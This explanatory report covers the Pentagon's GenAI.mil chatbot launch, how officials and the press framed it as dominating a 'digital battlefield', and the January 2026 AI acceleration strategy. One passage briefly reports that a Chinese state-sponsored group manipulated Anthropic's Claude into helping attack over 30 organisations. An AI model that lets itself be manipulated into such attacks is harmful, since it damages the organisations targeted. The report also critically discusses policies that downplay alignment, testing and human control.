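# Hegseth, GenAI.mil and the "digital battlefield": how the Pentagon and the press presented a military chatbot

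## What GenAI.mil is and how it was launched

GenAI.mil is the US military's website for commercial generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images in response to a typed request. It opened on 9 December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. For its first months it offered only Google's models, through Gemini for Government, the version of Gemini for US agencies. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, presented the site to his workforce as a way to outpace America's adversaries. On the same day, Google presented the same product mainly as a way to get through administrative work faster. Much of the later argument about GenAI.mil concerns that difference.

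The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, a change that MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes as a rebranding. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* gives the old name first and the new one in brackets, while the Pentagon's launch release uses only the new one. Hegseth therefore appears as "secretary of defense" in some reports and "secretary of war" in others. DOD, DoW and "the Pentagon", the name of the department's headquarters, all refer to the same organisation.

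### What a user sees

Users must be on a government computer connected to the department's unclassified network (NIPR), and they log in with a common access card, the department's standard identity card. A green banner at the top of the page lists what users may and may not share, and a notice reminds them to double-check the tool's output, according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an article for the Pentagon's own news service.

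The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to the whole service, contains the fullest public list of GenAI.mil's functions. The site's main feature is a chat window, where users type a question or instruction, can attach PDF, Word or plain-text files, and get a written reply. The site also saves past conversations and has a "deep research" mode for longer inquiries.

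In its launch statement, Google Cloud (2025) gave examples of intended uses: summarising a policy handbook, extracting the key terms from a statement of work (the document that tells a contractor what to deliver), generating a compliance checklist for a project, and writing a risk assessment for operational planning. The risk assessment is the closest of these to military operations, and the others are tasks that any large employer could have.

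GenAI.mil is the department's entrance page, and the chatbot's answers come from Google's models, running in Google's cloud. When versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined the page on 31 August 2026, Lopez recalled in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that in December 2025 it had simply held a link to Gemini.

The department describes the AI it offers on GenAI.mil as "frontier" AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) similarly described frontier companies as those leading the development of the most advanced models. Because models keep improving, one that was a frontier model at the launch may no longer be one a year later.

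### What information the site may hold

The department cleared GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information (CUI), government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as documents once stamped "For Official Use Only". The clearance matters because much routine military paperwork contains CUI, which staff may not put into the public version of a chatbot.

The clearance is based on a security grade called Impact Level 5 (IL5). The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, using a scale set out in the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the agency that runs the department's networks. Level 2 is for information already cleared for public release, and Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Level 5 covers CUI and also national security systems, meaning government computer systems with a military or intelligence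 function. Only Level 6 covers classified information, up to SECRET. An official in charge of the data decides which level it needs, according to Microsoft's guidance for government customers.

IL5 concerns how data is protected, not whether a model's answers are right. The launch release, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), describes the tools as "secure for operational use", and a reader might wrongly take "operational" to mean combat operations. Hegseth was more exact in his memo to staff, the Department of War's *Harness Artificial Intelligence Now with GenAI* (2025), which calls the platform secure for operational use on NIPR, the unclassified network.

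The Marine Corps forbids its members to enter anything classified, and it also bars personally identifiable information and protected health information, even when unclassified. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, an online guide for Marines, adds that submitting health or classified information is a security violation that leads to administrative or disciplinary action. At the launch, a planning staff could not paste a secret intelligence report into the chat window and ask for a summary.

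Some early users worried about who could see their questions and whether the companies would train models on them. Google Cloud said on the first day that it never uses the department's data on the platform to train its public models. More than a week after the launch, service members were still asking for clear guidance on data retention and logging inside the department.

### How the chatbot finds its answers

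Gemini is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. This process does not guarantee that the text is true. Engineers call output that reads plausibly but is false, or has no basis in any source, a hallucination. The Pentagon knew of the problem well before GenAI.mil. According to FedTech (2025), a departmental study group named Task Force Lima identified four limitations of generative AI at the end of 2024: hallucinations, security weaknesses, the difficulty of explaining a model's output, and the lack of good testing methods.

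GenAI.mil has two features meant to reduce hallucination. The first is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. A Marine might upload a regulation, for example, and ask what it requires in a particular case. The second is web grounding, in which the system searches the web, through Google Search in Gemini's case, and bases the answer on what it finds.

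The department said in its release that these features "ensure outputs are reliable" and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination. The claim of reduced risk is reasonable, but "ensure" is too strong, because a retrieved page can be wrong or out of date and a model can misread a correct one.

*The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), from the military technology news site DefenseScoop, quotes a defence official who criticised Gemini's sources. The official said earlier military chatbots drew on documents that users had collected for their own purposes, while Gemini seemed to draw by default on stored copies of web pages, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". A setting turns the feature off, but an inexperienced user probably wouldn't know to look for it.

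The official spoke anonymously and was partly inferring how the system worked from its behaviour. Gemini also reportedly puts citation markers beside material from the web, so a careful user can check it. Still, the objection has merit, because a small collection of approved texts is safer than the open web for a document that needs verifiable sources. A Google representative told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil uses "multimodal" RAG, meaning retrieval that covers more than text, but did not answer the outlet's specific questions.

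The Marine Corps warned that generative tools are "non-deterministic", meaning the same question can produce different answers, and that the output may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Marines must verify anything from GenAI.mil before they use it officially, and they remain accountable for the result.

### Before the launch

The military had chatbots before GenAI.mil. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to look for promising uses of generative AI and for its dangers, and the services adopted tools such as NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage. NIPRGPT, developed by the Air Force's research laboratory, already had much of what GenAI.mil would offer. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* lists stored chats, RAG, uploads in the same three file formats and clearance for CUI at IL5. It also warns that places were limited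 and that applicants might be put on a waiting list.

GenAI.mil's advantages were therefore its commercial model, its connection to the web and its capacity to serve everyone. Collen Roller, the founder of NIPRGPT, told GovCIO Media & Research (*GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*) that he hoped the move to the new platform would improve adoption and make powerful commercial models easier to reach. But the defence official who criticised web grounding said people were "furious" at getting less capability than NIPRGPT had given them.

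On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. The contracts helped prepare the way for a commercial platform, and the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each. Their stated purpose was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI software carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The CDAO did not mention a chatbot for the whole workforce, but it said it was already supplying general-purpose models to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff through an Army system built on AskSage.

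The White House released its AI Action Plan, a programme for American leadership in the technology, the same month. Under the plan, the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). The Pentagon later presented GenAI.mil as its way of carrying out the plan.

### The launch in December 2025

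Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, began the public announcement on Monday 8 December. He told reporters that his office would start pushing AI tools to all three million users in the coming "days and weeks", according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform*. He spoke of "different classification levels", but GenAI.mil opened the next day for unclassified work only.

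Many employees learned of the site from a pop-up. It showed a stylised GenAI.mil logo above a line about victory and innovation, a link, and the words "I want YOU to use AI". Some Pentagon staff suspected a cybersecurity test. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that office colleagues wondered whether an adversary had hacked their computers. Lopez, writing on 9 December, said the pop-up had appeared the day before, but DefenseScoop dated it to the 9th, and Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated DefenseScoop's date. The message may have reached different offices at different times.

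The rest of the official launch took place on Tuesday 9 December. Hegseth emailed all personnel a memo, which Arroyo (2025) summarised in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* for the legal and security publication Lawfare. In the memo, Hegseth introduced Gemini as the first of several AI applications, suitable for writing documents, asking questions, doing research and formatting content, and told staff to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". He also posted a video on X. Michael unveiled the platform in person at a conference in Washington, and the department and Google each issued a press release. Posters around the Pentagon showed Hegseth pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam, with the same slogan as the pop-up.

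The memo and the video ended the fear of a cyberattack but left many users unsure what to do next. The department had promised free training, and Lopez's article gave the address of an online course. More than a week later, several people told DefenseScoop that they had seen no comprehensive guide or formal training. Both accounts can be true, since voluntary online material falls short of the instruction that troops normally receive with new equipment. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said he would stay off the platform until someone told him which workflows it was for.

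### Who built it and who runs it

Early accounts of GenAI.mil credit different offices, and a reorganisation inside the Pentagon explains most of the confusion. The department's release credits the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell in the Office of Research and Engineering, while Google named the CDAO as the customer that had selected Gemini. According to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the CDAO created the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and gave it the priority uses that Task Force Lima had identified. Michael then brought both the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit under Research and Engineering, so the cell, the CDAO and Michael's office are in one chain of command.

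An Air Force team from the Enterprise IT and Cyber Infrastructure Division at Hanscom Air Force Base also helped to develop and launch the site, as Lane reports in *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*. The team's program manager, Major Gage Egierski, said that the CDAO and its cell had led the work. The CDAO also receives users' feedback, and by July 2026 it had set up a GenAI.mil Task Force led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain. The task force's members work inside military units to help them adopt the tools, as Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*.

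### What happened in January 2026

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's wider AI plans a month after GenAI.mil opened, and these later announcements are easily mistaken for the launch. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, dates three memoranda to 9 January and a speech by Hegseth to 12 January. In the strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) made GenAI.mil one of its leading AI projects and aimed to offer models "at all classification levels", well beyond what the site could do at the time.

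The individual services began to adopt the platform that month. Their members already had access, so adoption mainly meant choosing GenAI.mil over the services' own tools. The Marine Corps was first. Its message of 21 January directed Marines to the new site for general-purpose use and announced the end of NIPRGPT, though they could still use other authorised systems such as CamoGPT. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to* reported on 2 February that the Army, Air Force and Space Force had announced their adoption on social media in the last week of January. A Navy spokesperson confirmed the same day that the Navy had made the platform mandatory. The Army kept its existing models available. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, continued to develop its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton.

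## Who said "digital battlefield", and what the sentence claims

The phrase "digital battlefield" comes from the unsigned text of the Pentagon's press release of 9 December 2025, outside the passages that quote Hegseth and Emil Michael, his chief technology officer. In a video he posted on X that day, Hegseth promised that the software could analyse video or images "at unprecedented speed". News outlets soon printed the two statements side by side, and one of them, Gizmodo, attributed the battlefield line to Hegseth.

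### The launch texts compared

| Text | Speaker | Audience | Benefit promised | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video on X | Hegseth | The public, and "every American warrior" | Research, document formatting and fast analysis of video or images | "future of American warfare", "more lethal" |
| Press release | The department, quoting Michael and Hegseth | Press and public | A "more efficient and battle-ready enterprise" and American leadership in AI | "digital battlefield", "force multiplier" |
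| Memo | Hegseth | All service members, civilian staff and contractors | Less wasted time, and a lead over adversaries | "battle rhythm", "teammate" |
| Email | Hegseth | The same workforce | The same as in the memo | The same as in the memo |

The video is the most warlike of the four. Fox Business' *Pentagon launches military AI platform powered by Google Gemini for defense operations* quotes it at length. "The future of American warfare is here, and it's spelled AI," Hegseth said, adding that America's adversaries were advancing along with the technology. The Blaze's *America's next Manifest Destiny* quotes a later passage, in which he said the United States would lead by "revolutionizing the way we win".

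He then said the models let users "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery at unprecedented speed". Image analysis comes last, after two ordinary office tasks, and the word "even" presents it as a surprising extra. Hegseth did not say what kind of video he meant or what he was comparing the speed with. Reporters transcribed the line slightly differently (Axios has "in unprecedented speed", for example), but they all gave the tasks in the same order.

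Hegseth's promise of a "more lethal" force was about more than the chatbot. He said the Pentagon would keep fielding "the world's best technology" to make the force more lethal, and Fox Business took him to mean that the effort would not stop with GenAI.mil. His written post on X, quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Hegseth Announces New Military Platform Dubbed 'Future Of American Warfare'*, made the same two points about powerful models and a more lethal force. 404 Media's headline, *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*, combined them into a single claim about the chatbot. The article itself was more careful and noted that Hegseth had not talked about weapons.

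The memo, reproduced in full in a forum post titled *I expect every member of the Department to log in, learn it*, uses calmer language. It mentions only office tasks such as writing and research, and doesn't refer to a digital battlefield, video or images. Hegseth did use a military term when he wrote that AI should be in each employee's "battle rhythm every single day". A battle rhythm is a headquarters' regular schedule of meetings, briefings and reports, so the phrase suits office work better than it first appears to.

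In the memo, Hegseth also came closer than anywhere else in the launch texts to explaining how a chatbot might help in war. He wrote that GenAI.mil cuts wasted time, which frees more of the department's effort for "decisive results for the warfighter". On that account, the military benefit is indirect, because staff finish their paperwork sooner and spend the saved time supporting troops. Near the end, he predicted that by mastering the tool "we will outpace our adversaries".

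The email repeats the memo under the greeting "Men and Women of the Department of War". Lopez quoted the email on 9 December, but a copy that a social-media user named hoco posted is time-stamped 11:41 a.m. on 10 December. The department may have sent it in batches, or twice.

The only other mention of images is in Lopez's article, which reports that when someone asked the chatbot how it would help the department's mission, it listed processing and analysing satellite images among its abilities. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of what it can do, and Hegseth had no part in this one.

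### What the release says will dominate

In the release, Hegseth said the department was "pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence as a fighting force" and that AI tools offered "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency". "As a fighting force" probably describes the department rather than the AI, though the grammar allows either. A reporter could accurately quote him as either a war leader or a manager. Gizmodo used the "fighting force" half under its headline, while Small Wars Journal's January essay *GenAI.mil* (2026) quoted the half about efficiency.

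The words "dominate", "dominant" and "dominance" appear a total of six times in the release: four times in the unsigned text, twice in Michael's quotation and never in Hegseth's. Michael spoke of a "global race for AI dominance" and called AI "America's next Manifest Destiny", a reference to the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to expand across the continent.

The Department of War wrote that Gemini for Government supports agentic workflows, encourages staff to experiment and brings about "an AI-driven culture change that will dominate the digital battlefield" far into the future. Gemini is the subject of the sentence, but the subject of "will dominate" is the culture change.

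Since a culture cannot literally dominate a battlefield, the sentence is best read as claiming that a military whose members habitually use AI will beat one whose members do not. For that to be true, Gemini has to change how three million people work, and their new habits have to produce an advantage over an enemy. The claim could prove false even if the software is excellent, because staff ignore it or rivals change just as fast. In its release, the department named no rival and offered no way to tell whether the culture had changed.

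It did make direct claims about the software elsewhere in the release. It wrote that Gemini offers "unmatched analytical and creative power" and that frontier AI will be a "force multiplier" for every warfighter, meaning something that lets a unit do the work of a larger one. These are testable claims about the product, while the battlefield sentence is a forecast about an institution.

A month later, in the Department of War's January strategy memorandum, Hegseth described the intended culture more fully. He wrote that becoming "AI-first" meant more than adding AI to existing work. Staff would have to rebuild each process as if today's AI had existed when it was first designed, a much larger change than using Gemini to draft emails. He also wanted the department to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables".

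The phrase "digital battlefield" appears neither in that memorandum nor in the official transcript of Hegseth's 12 January speech, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He spoke of troops who make "life and death decisions on the battlefield", and separately warned against "sprinkling AI onto old tactics like digital pixie dust". He called the launch of GenAI.mil a first step toward changing how the department "does business" with frontier AI.

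### How the two statements came together

Bloomberg published *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) at 11:16 a.m. Washington time on launch day. The article first quotes Hegseth's line about the future of warfare from the video, adding that the software would help the military quickly analyse video and imagery. The next paragraph attributes the words about a culture change that will "dominate the digital battlefield" to a Pentagon statement. Both attributions are correct.

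The shortening still changed the impression. Bloomberg left out research and document formatting, keeping only image analysis from the uses in the video. It also attributed the expected culture change to the platform rather than to Gemini. A reader who sees fast image analysis in one paragraph and a digital battlefield in the next will easily imagine a system that searches surveillance footage for targets, which neither the video nor the release describes.

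Matthew Adams used almost the same two paragraphs that day in Stars and Stripes, the newspaper that covers the US military for its members. His article gives Hegseth's name and full title in the opening sentence and again in the shared passage, where Bloomberg first mentioned him. The repetition suggests that Bloomberg's wording came first, and newspapers often reuse agency copy. Adams also credited the battlefield phrase to the Pentagon and added quotations from the memo, including the line that AI "should be your teammate".

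Two days later, the news-summary site Newser drew on both reports in *Pentagon Launches New AI Platform* (2025). Newser described Hegseth as "highlighting" the rapid sorting of video and imagery, although he had listed it last. It quoted the phrase "AI-driven culture change" but paraphrased the rest, describing the change as "meant to shape how the US fights in digital domains". This is milder and narrower than a claim of dominance, since "digital domains" suggests fighting inside computer networks, which the Pentagon had not specified.

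Gizmodo's *Pete Hegseth Chooses Google Gemini to Lead the First Front* misattributes the sentence to Hegseth. It quotes his remarks in the release and the video accurately, but then mocks "Hegseth's bluster about creating" a culture change that would dominate the digital battlefield. The mistake is understandable, because the release came from Hegseth's department and quoted him using similar language. He is still answerable for what his department publishes.

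Gizmodo's criticism still holds after the correction. It contrasted the battlefield line with Google's list of unclassified uses, such as administrative tasks and onboarding new employees, and that contrast is just as sharp if the line is the Pentagon's. Hegseth still doesn't come across as a moderate, given what he said about warfare and lethality in the video, but it would be wrong to quote the phrase as his personal forecast for the software.

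Axios covered the same video and release on the same day but left out the battlefield phrase. It instead used the department's statement that AI tools had reached every desktop in the Pentagon and at American bases around the world.

The promise about images also changed as writers repeated it. By 19 January, Small Wars Journal was listing "analyzing drone footage" among Hegseth's examples. The memo has nothing about drones, and in the video he referred only to "video or imagery". It is reasonable to guess that a military would want to analyse drone footage, but the new wording makes a general remark about video sound like a description of reconnaissance.

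### What "digital battlefield" could mean

The phrase could refer to cyber operations, the attack and defence of computer networks. The US military treats cyberspace as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, and its cyber units use similar language. An Army Cyber Command story that reappeared on MilitarySpot as *How AI is Transforming Army Defensive Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a battlefield that "is spread across global networks" and front lines that are "entirely digital". Two AI tools in the story, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, let soldiers search huge stores of network data in plain English to find intruders. The release on GenAI.mil mentions nothing comparable, and its remarks on security are about protecting the department's own information.

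An older meaning of the phrase is war fought using shared data. Kozaryn (2000), in *Tactical Internet Key to Digital Battlefield*, described it for the Pentagon's news service after a ride in a Humvee at Fort Hood, Texas. A computer in the front seat showed friendly vehicles as blue icons on a digital map. When a scout saw an enemy tank, he typed in its position, and a red icon appeared on screens throughout the force. Nextgov's *Soldiers take digital battlefield* (2001) used the phrase for a large exercise by the Army's first "digitized" division. Major General B.B. Bell, who commanded the Army's armor center, hoped such information would let troops find the enemy before they made contact.

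Some of the language of the GenAI.mil release was already in use then. Lieutenant Colonel Jeff Bedey, the commander in Kozaryn's Humvee, called the computers a "cultural change" for officers of his generation and predicted that they would be "a great combat multiplier". The computers had a direct use in combat, since Bedey's screen showed where the enemy was and he could steer away or attack. Industry still uses "digital battlefield" in this sense. *The Digital Battlefield*, an article in the trade magazine Microwaves & RF, covers wireless links between forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The Pentagon described no such links for GenAI.mil, and at its launch the site ran only on the unclassified office network.

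The battlefield may also be a metaphor for technological competition, won by the side that builds and adopts better AI. The release fits this meaning best. Michael's quotation is about a race, the opening paragraphs are about an "AI-first" workforce and a presidential demand for technological superiority, and the last sentence is about making the United States "the global leader in AI". In January, Hegseth also called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and wrote of an "AI arms race".

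Some evidence supports a more literal reading. The department also wrote of "operational dominance" and of warfighters wielding AI. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out GenAI platform to all personnel, using Google's Gemini*, Michael wanted AI for intelligence analysis and for "warfighting" functions such as logistics planning and combat simulations. He expected to start with the whole workforce and then apply the lessons to classified networks. But these were plans for later, and he described them at conferences rather than in the release. The January strategy listed GenAI.mil under "Enterprise" and gave AI for battle management to a separate project, Agent Network, under "Warfighting".

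## The Pentagon's case for a military advantage

The forecast of a "culture change" that would dominate the battlefield rests on a wider argument, which Pentagon officials made in pieces over about a year. They argued that America's rivals are adopting AI for war, that whoever adopts it faster will decide and act faster, and that buying commercial models is the quickest way to get it. If the whole workforce used the models daily, the argument went, people would become skilled and learn where AI helps, and the hours they saved on paperwork would add to fighting power. Hegseth came closest to stating the whole argument in January 2026, in a speech at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas and in the AI Acceleration Strategy, the six-page memorandum behind the speech.

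### Rivals and speed

At Starbase, Hegseth contrasted America's "peacetime science fair" with the "wartime arms race" of its potential adversaries, according to the Department of War's transcript. He did not name those adversaries in the speech or the memorandum. GovCIO Media, in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, interpreted the plan as partly a response to China's military build-up.

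Some evidence supports the claim about rivals. Emelia Probasco, a Navy veteran and former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fox News that China is experimenting rapidly with AI "across all domains of warfare", such as to pick out people to target for espionage and to build better cyberattacks. Rebecca Grant, in *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*, cites an espionage case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, to attack more than 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. None of this involves a chatbot for office staff, a contrast Probasco drew herself. The Claude case also shows that a rival can use an American commercial model, so merely having one is not much of an advantage.

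The US government has not always acted as if the race were close. In December 2025, the month GenAI.mil opened, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips, powerful processors for running AI. Fox News reported that some lawmakers thought the decision was strategic, while others called it a dangerous concession.

By September 2026 the department was using the argument about rivals against calls to slow AI development. Its top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but it doesn't address a slowdown that rivals would join.

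Officials call the benefit of speed "decision superiority", which roughly means understanding a situation and choosing what to do sooner and better than the enemy. In an August 2025 speech covered in *DOD Official Says AI, Other Innovations Will Transform Future Warfighting* (Vergun, 2025), Michael argued that AI can quickly combine a great deal of information and so help troops work out what is happening around them and what tactics the enemy might use. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, made the same case that December, calling AI "the nonlinear tool" that would give the country this superiority. Michael's office linked decision superiority to procurement in the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, saying the Pentagon had to match the pace of private AI companies to keep its edge in battlefield decisions.

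This conflates how fast the department installs new software with how fast a commander can decide under fire, and the commander's decisions have to be good as well as quick. New software may well help the commander, but a headquarters could receive a new model every month and still take days to approve a plan.

Hegseth accepted some loss of reliability for the sake of speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users want. He offered no evidence for this ranking, and he applied it both to tools that draft letters and to software that helps to manage a battle. It is easy to accept for letters, because someone can read them before they go out, but much harder to accept for battle software.

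### Commercial models for the whole workforce

Michael's case for buying AI rather than building it is largely economic. He told reporters in January that the companies had invested "hundreds of billions of dollars" in their models and that the department had never used AI to its full potential. Hegseth also complained that traditional defence contractors take a decade to deliver a system that arrives late and costs ten times what it should.

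Both points are reasonable, but rivals can also buy or copy commercial technology. Hegseth partly conceded this at Starbase. He said authoritarian governments could copy American inventions or "distill" American models (train their own models on the output of American ones), but could not reproduce a culture of open research. If so, the lasting advantage has to come from how Americans use the models, which is why the three million users matter to the Pentagon's case.

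Days before the launch, Michael told a defence conference in California that the department was "vastly under-utilizing AI relative to the general population", according to Breaking Defense. He made an exception for Paparo's command, whose lessons his office was passing to others. Six months later, DefenseScoop (2026) reported, he told the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that employees had not known where to find AI, what they could use it for or what the rules were, "so we just blew through that". On this view, people should get access first and then discover the uses for themselves. At Starbase, Hegseth gave the example of an Army captain, Drennan Greene, who had just emailed him a detailed plan for using AI in his unit.

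Probasco made the best version of this argument. She told Fox News that before GenAI.mil, people used weaker tools or probably experimented on their home computers, against the rules. GenAI.mil gave them a secure place to learn what the models were good and bad at, which she called "the critical first step in training". She expected it to have a big effect on the department's everyday work.

But she did not think such tools fully change war, and said that using a chatbot to think through a problem or write talking points is "not what's going to win the war". The systems that might give the United States an advantage had been in development for years, and the Pentagon would not hand them to every service member. GenAI.mil could still prepare people for those systems. An officer who has caught a chatbot making up a regulation may be slower to trust a computer's suggestion in combat, but nobody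 has yet shown that caution learned from a chatbot carries over to combat.

The most concrete claim is about staff work. In June 2026 Michael said he had loaded the papers for an annual report to Congress into an AI tool and got a draft in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth had expressed the military purpose in a separate memorandum on buying weapons, where he sought to move resources "from the bureaucracy to the battlefield". Armies do depend on staff work, such as writing orders and arranging fuel.

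According to Fortune, Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If AI saved 195 hours on each, as in Michael's example, the total would be 273,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 130 full-time employees in an organisation of three million. Reports to Congress are a small part of military paperwork, so the full saving could be far larger. Commanders would still have to move the freed staff to work that helps troops, and the reports would have to stay accurate, because Congress uses them to supervise the military.

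Grant was more enthusiastic than Probasco. She called putting agentic AI into the hands of troops "the next revolution for the military" and said Hegseth had "made the leap" with GenAI.mil. To support this, she quoted two officers who had written in the Army's Field Artillery journal that agentic AI could respond to changing battle conditions and help solve complex problems on its own. But the officers were describing what such software might do in combat, while Grant's own example of what Gemini could do at the unclassified level was improving contracting.

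Grant writes for the Lexington Institute, a think tank that takes money from the defence industry. Its chief operating officer, Loren Thompson, named Boeing, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin as donors in an older Washington Free Beacon article, *Conflict of Interest*. The institute is open about this. In *Big Mouths For Weapons Spending Are Mum On Industry Backers*, Grant (2023) praised Thompson for always identifying its contributors when he wrote about them. None of the three companies supplies the models on GenAI.mil, so the funding doesn't give Grant an obvious stake in Gemini, but it is a reason to expect sympathy for military spending on technology in general.

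### The January speech and strategy

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, introduced Hegseth's speech at Starbase on 12 January 2026. Hegseth announced that Grok would be available on GenAI.mil later that month, but it was not added until the end of August. He also appointed Cameron Stanley to run the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, and made Michael the department's only chief technology officer.

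The core of the strategy is a set of seven "pace-setting projects" in warfighting, intelligence and enterprise uses. Michael had explained these three areas to DefenseScoop (2025) the day before GenAI.mil opened. Enterprise uses are those any large organisation might adopt to make its workers more productive. For intelligence, he wanted computers to go through satellite data that the department collects but never analyses.

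| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with AI, and against it |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
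| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Replacing fixed military postures with "dynamic pressure" to deter enemies |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Giving all personnel leading AI models, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A standard method for building AI agents that do office work |

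Each project has one leader, who reports progress every month to Michael and to the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration with real users within six months. He also told every service, combatant command and defence agency to choose at least three projects of its own to follow soon after, and the CDAO was to rank them all by speed and impact.

The strategy sets unusually specific measures of speed. In the memorandum, the Department of War required new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main test for choosing suppliers. Stanley's office had 30 days to define "deployment velocity" metrics for the seven projects. It also had to measure how much people used each AI system and its effect on missions, and these results would largely decide which systems kept their funding. Because usage is far easier to measure than an effect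 on missions, the department risks mistaking popular tools for effective ones.

Hegseth also ordered the services to give the CDAO a catalogue of their data within 30 days. The department had first ordered such catalogues in May 2021. Any office that refused a request for data had seven days to justify itself to Michael. At Starbase, Hegseth called data hoarding "a national security risk" and said Feinberg could fire people or withhold money over it. Intelligence agencies within the department had to open their data too. Hegseth wanted the data shared because, he said, two decades of operations had given the United States combat data that no other military could match. But much of that fighting was against insurgents, and he did not explain how well the records would apply to a war with a major power.

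Hegseth set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Michael that can waive any rule not required by law. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, described its purpose as getting rid of "naysayers". Hegseth's list of barriers included slow contracting and hiring, and also "test and evaluation", which is how the military finds out whether equipment works. Task Force Lima had already warned that good tests for generative AI were lacking. Some tests surely are slow for no good reason, but officials who treat testing mainly as a delay will find it harder to learn whether a model gives the advantage they expect.

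Hegseth also promised that leading AI models would be "on every unclassified and classified network" very soon. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. In the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, officials said the tools would combine data, help troops understand a situation better and support their decisions.

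The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). They bring commercial AI much closer to military operations than the unclassified site could. However, the department did not say when the models would be available or whether staff would reach them through GenAI.mil.

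### The ethics objection

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticised Hegseth for leaving out any mention of the ethical use of AI. The Biden administration's 2023 strategy had also favoured rapid adoption of commercial models, so the article objected more to the missing limits than to the speed. It focused on an order to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under that wording, AI has to meet only the legal standard for any use of force, with no special requirement for human control. Hegseth had also left in place the department's existing preference for human control, and Defense One feared that commanders would interpret the two in different ways.

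The existing directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Hegseth left it in place but ordered the CDAO to bring all AI policy guidance into line with his strategy, which makes the directive's future harder to predict. A 2024 Biden administration framework had also banned certain uses, including any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. It was unclear in January whether those bans still applied, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*.

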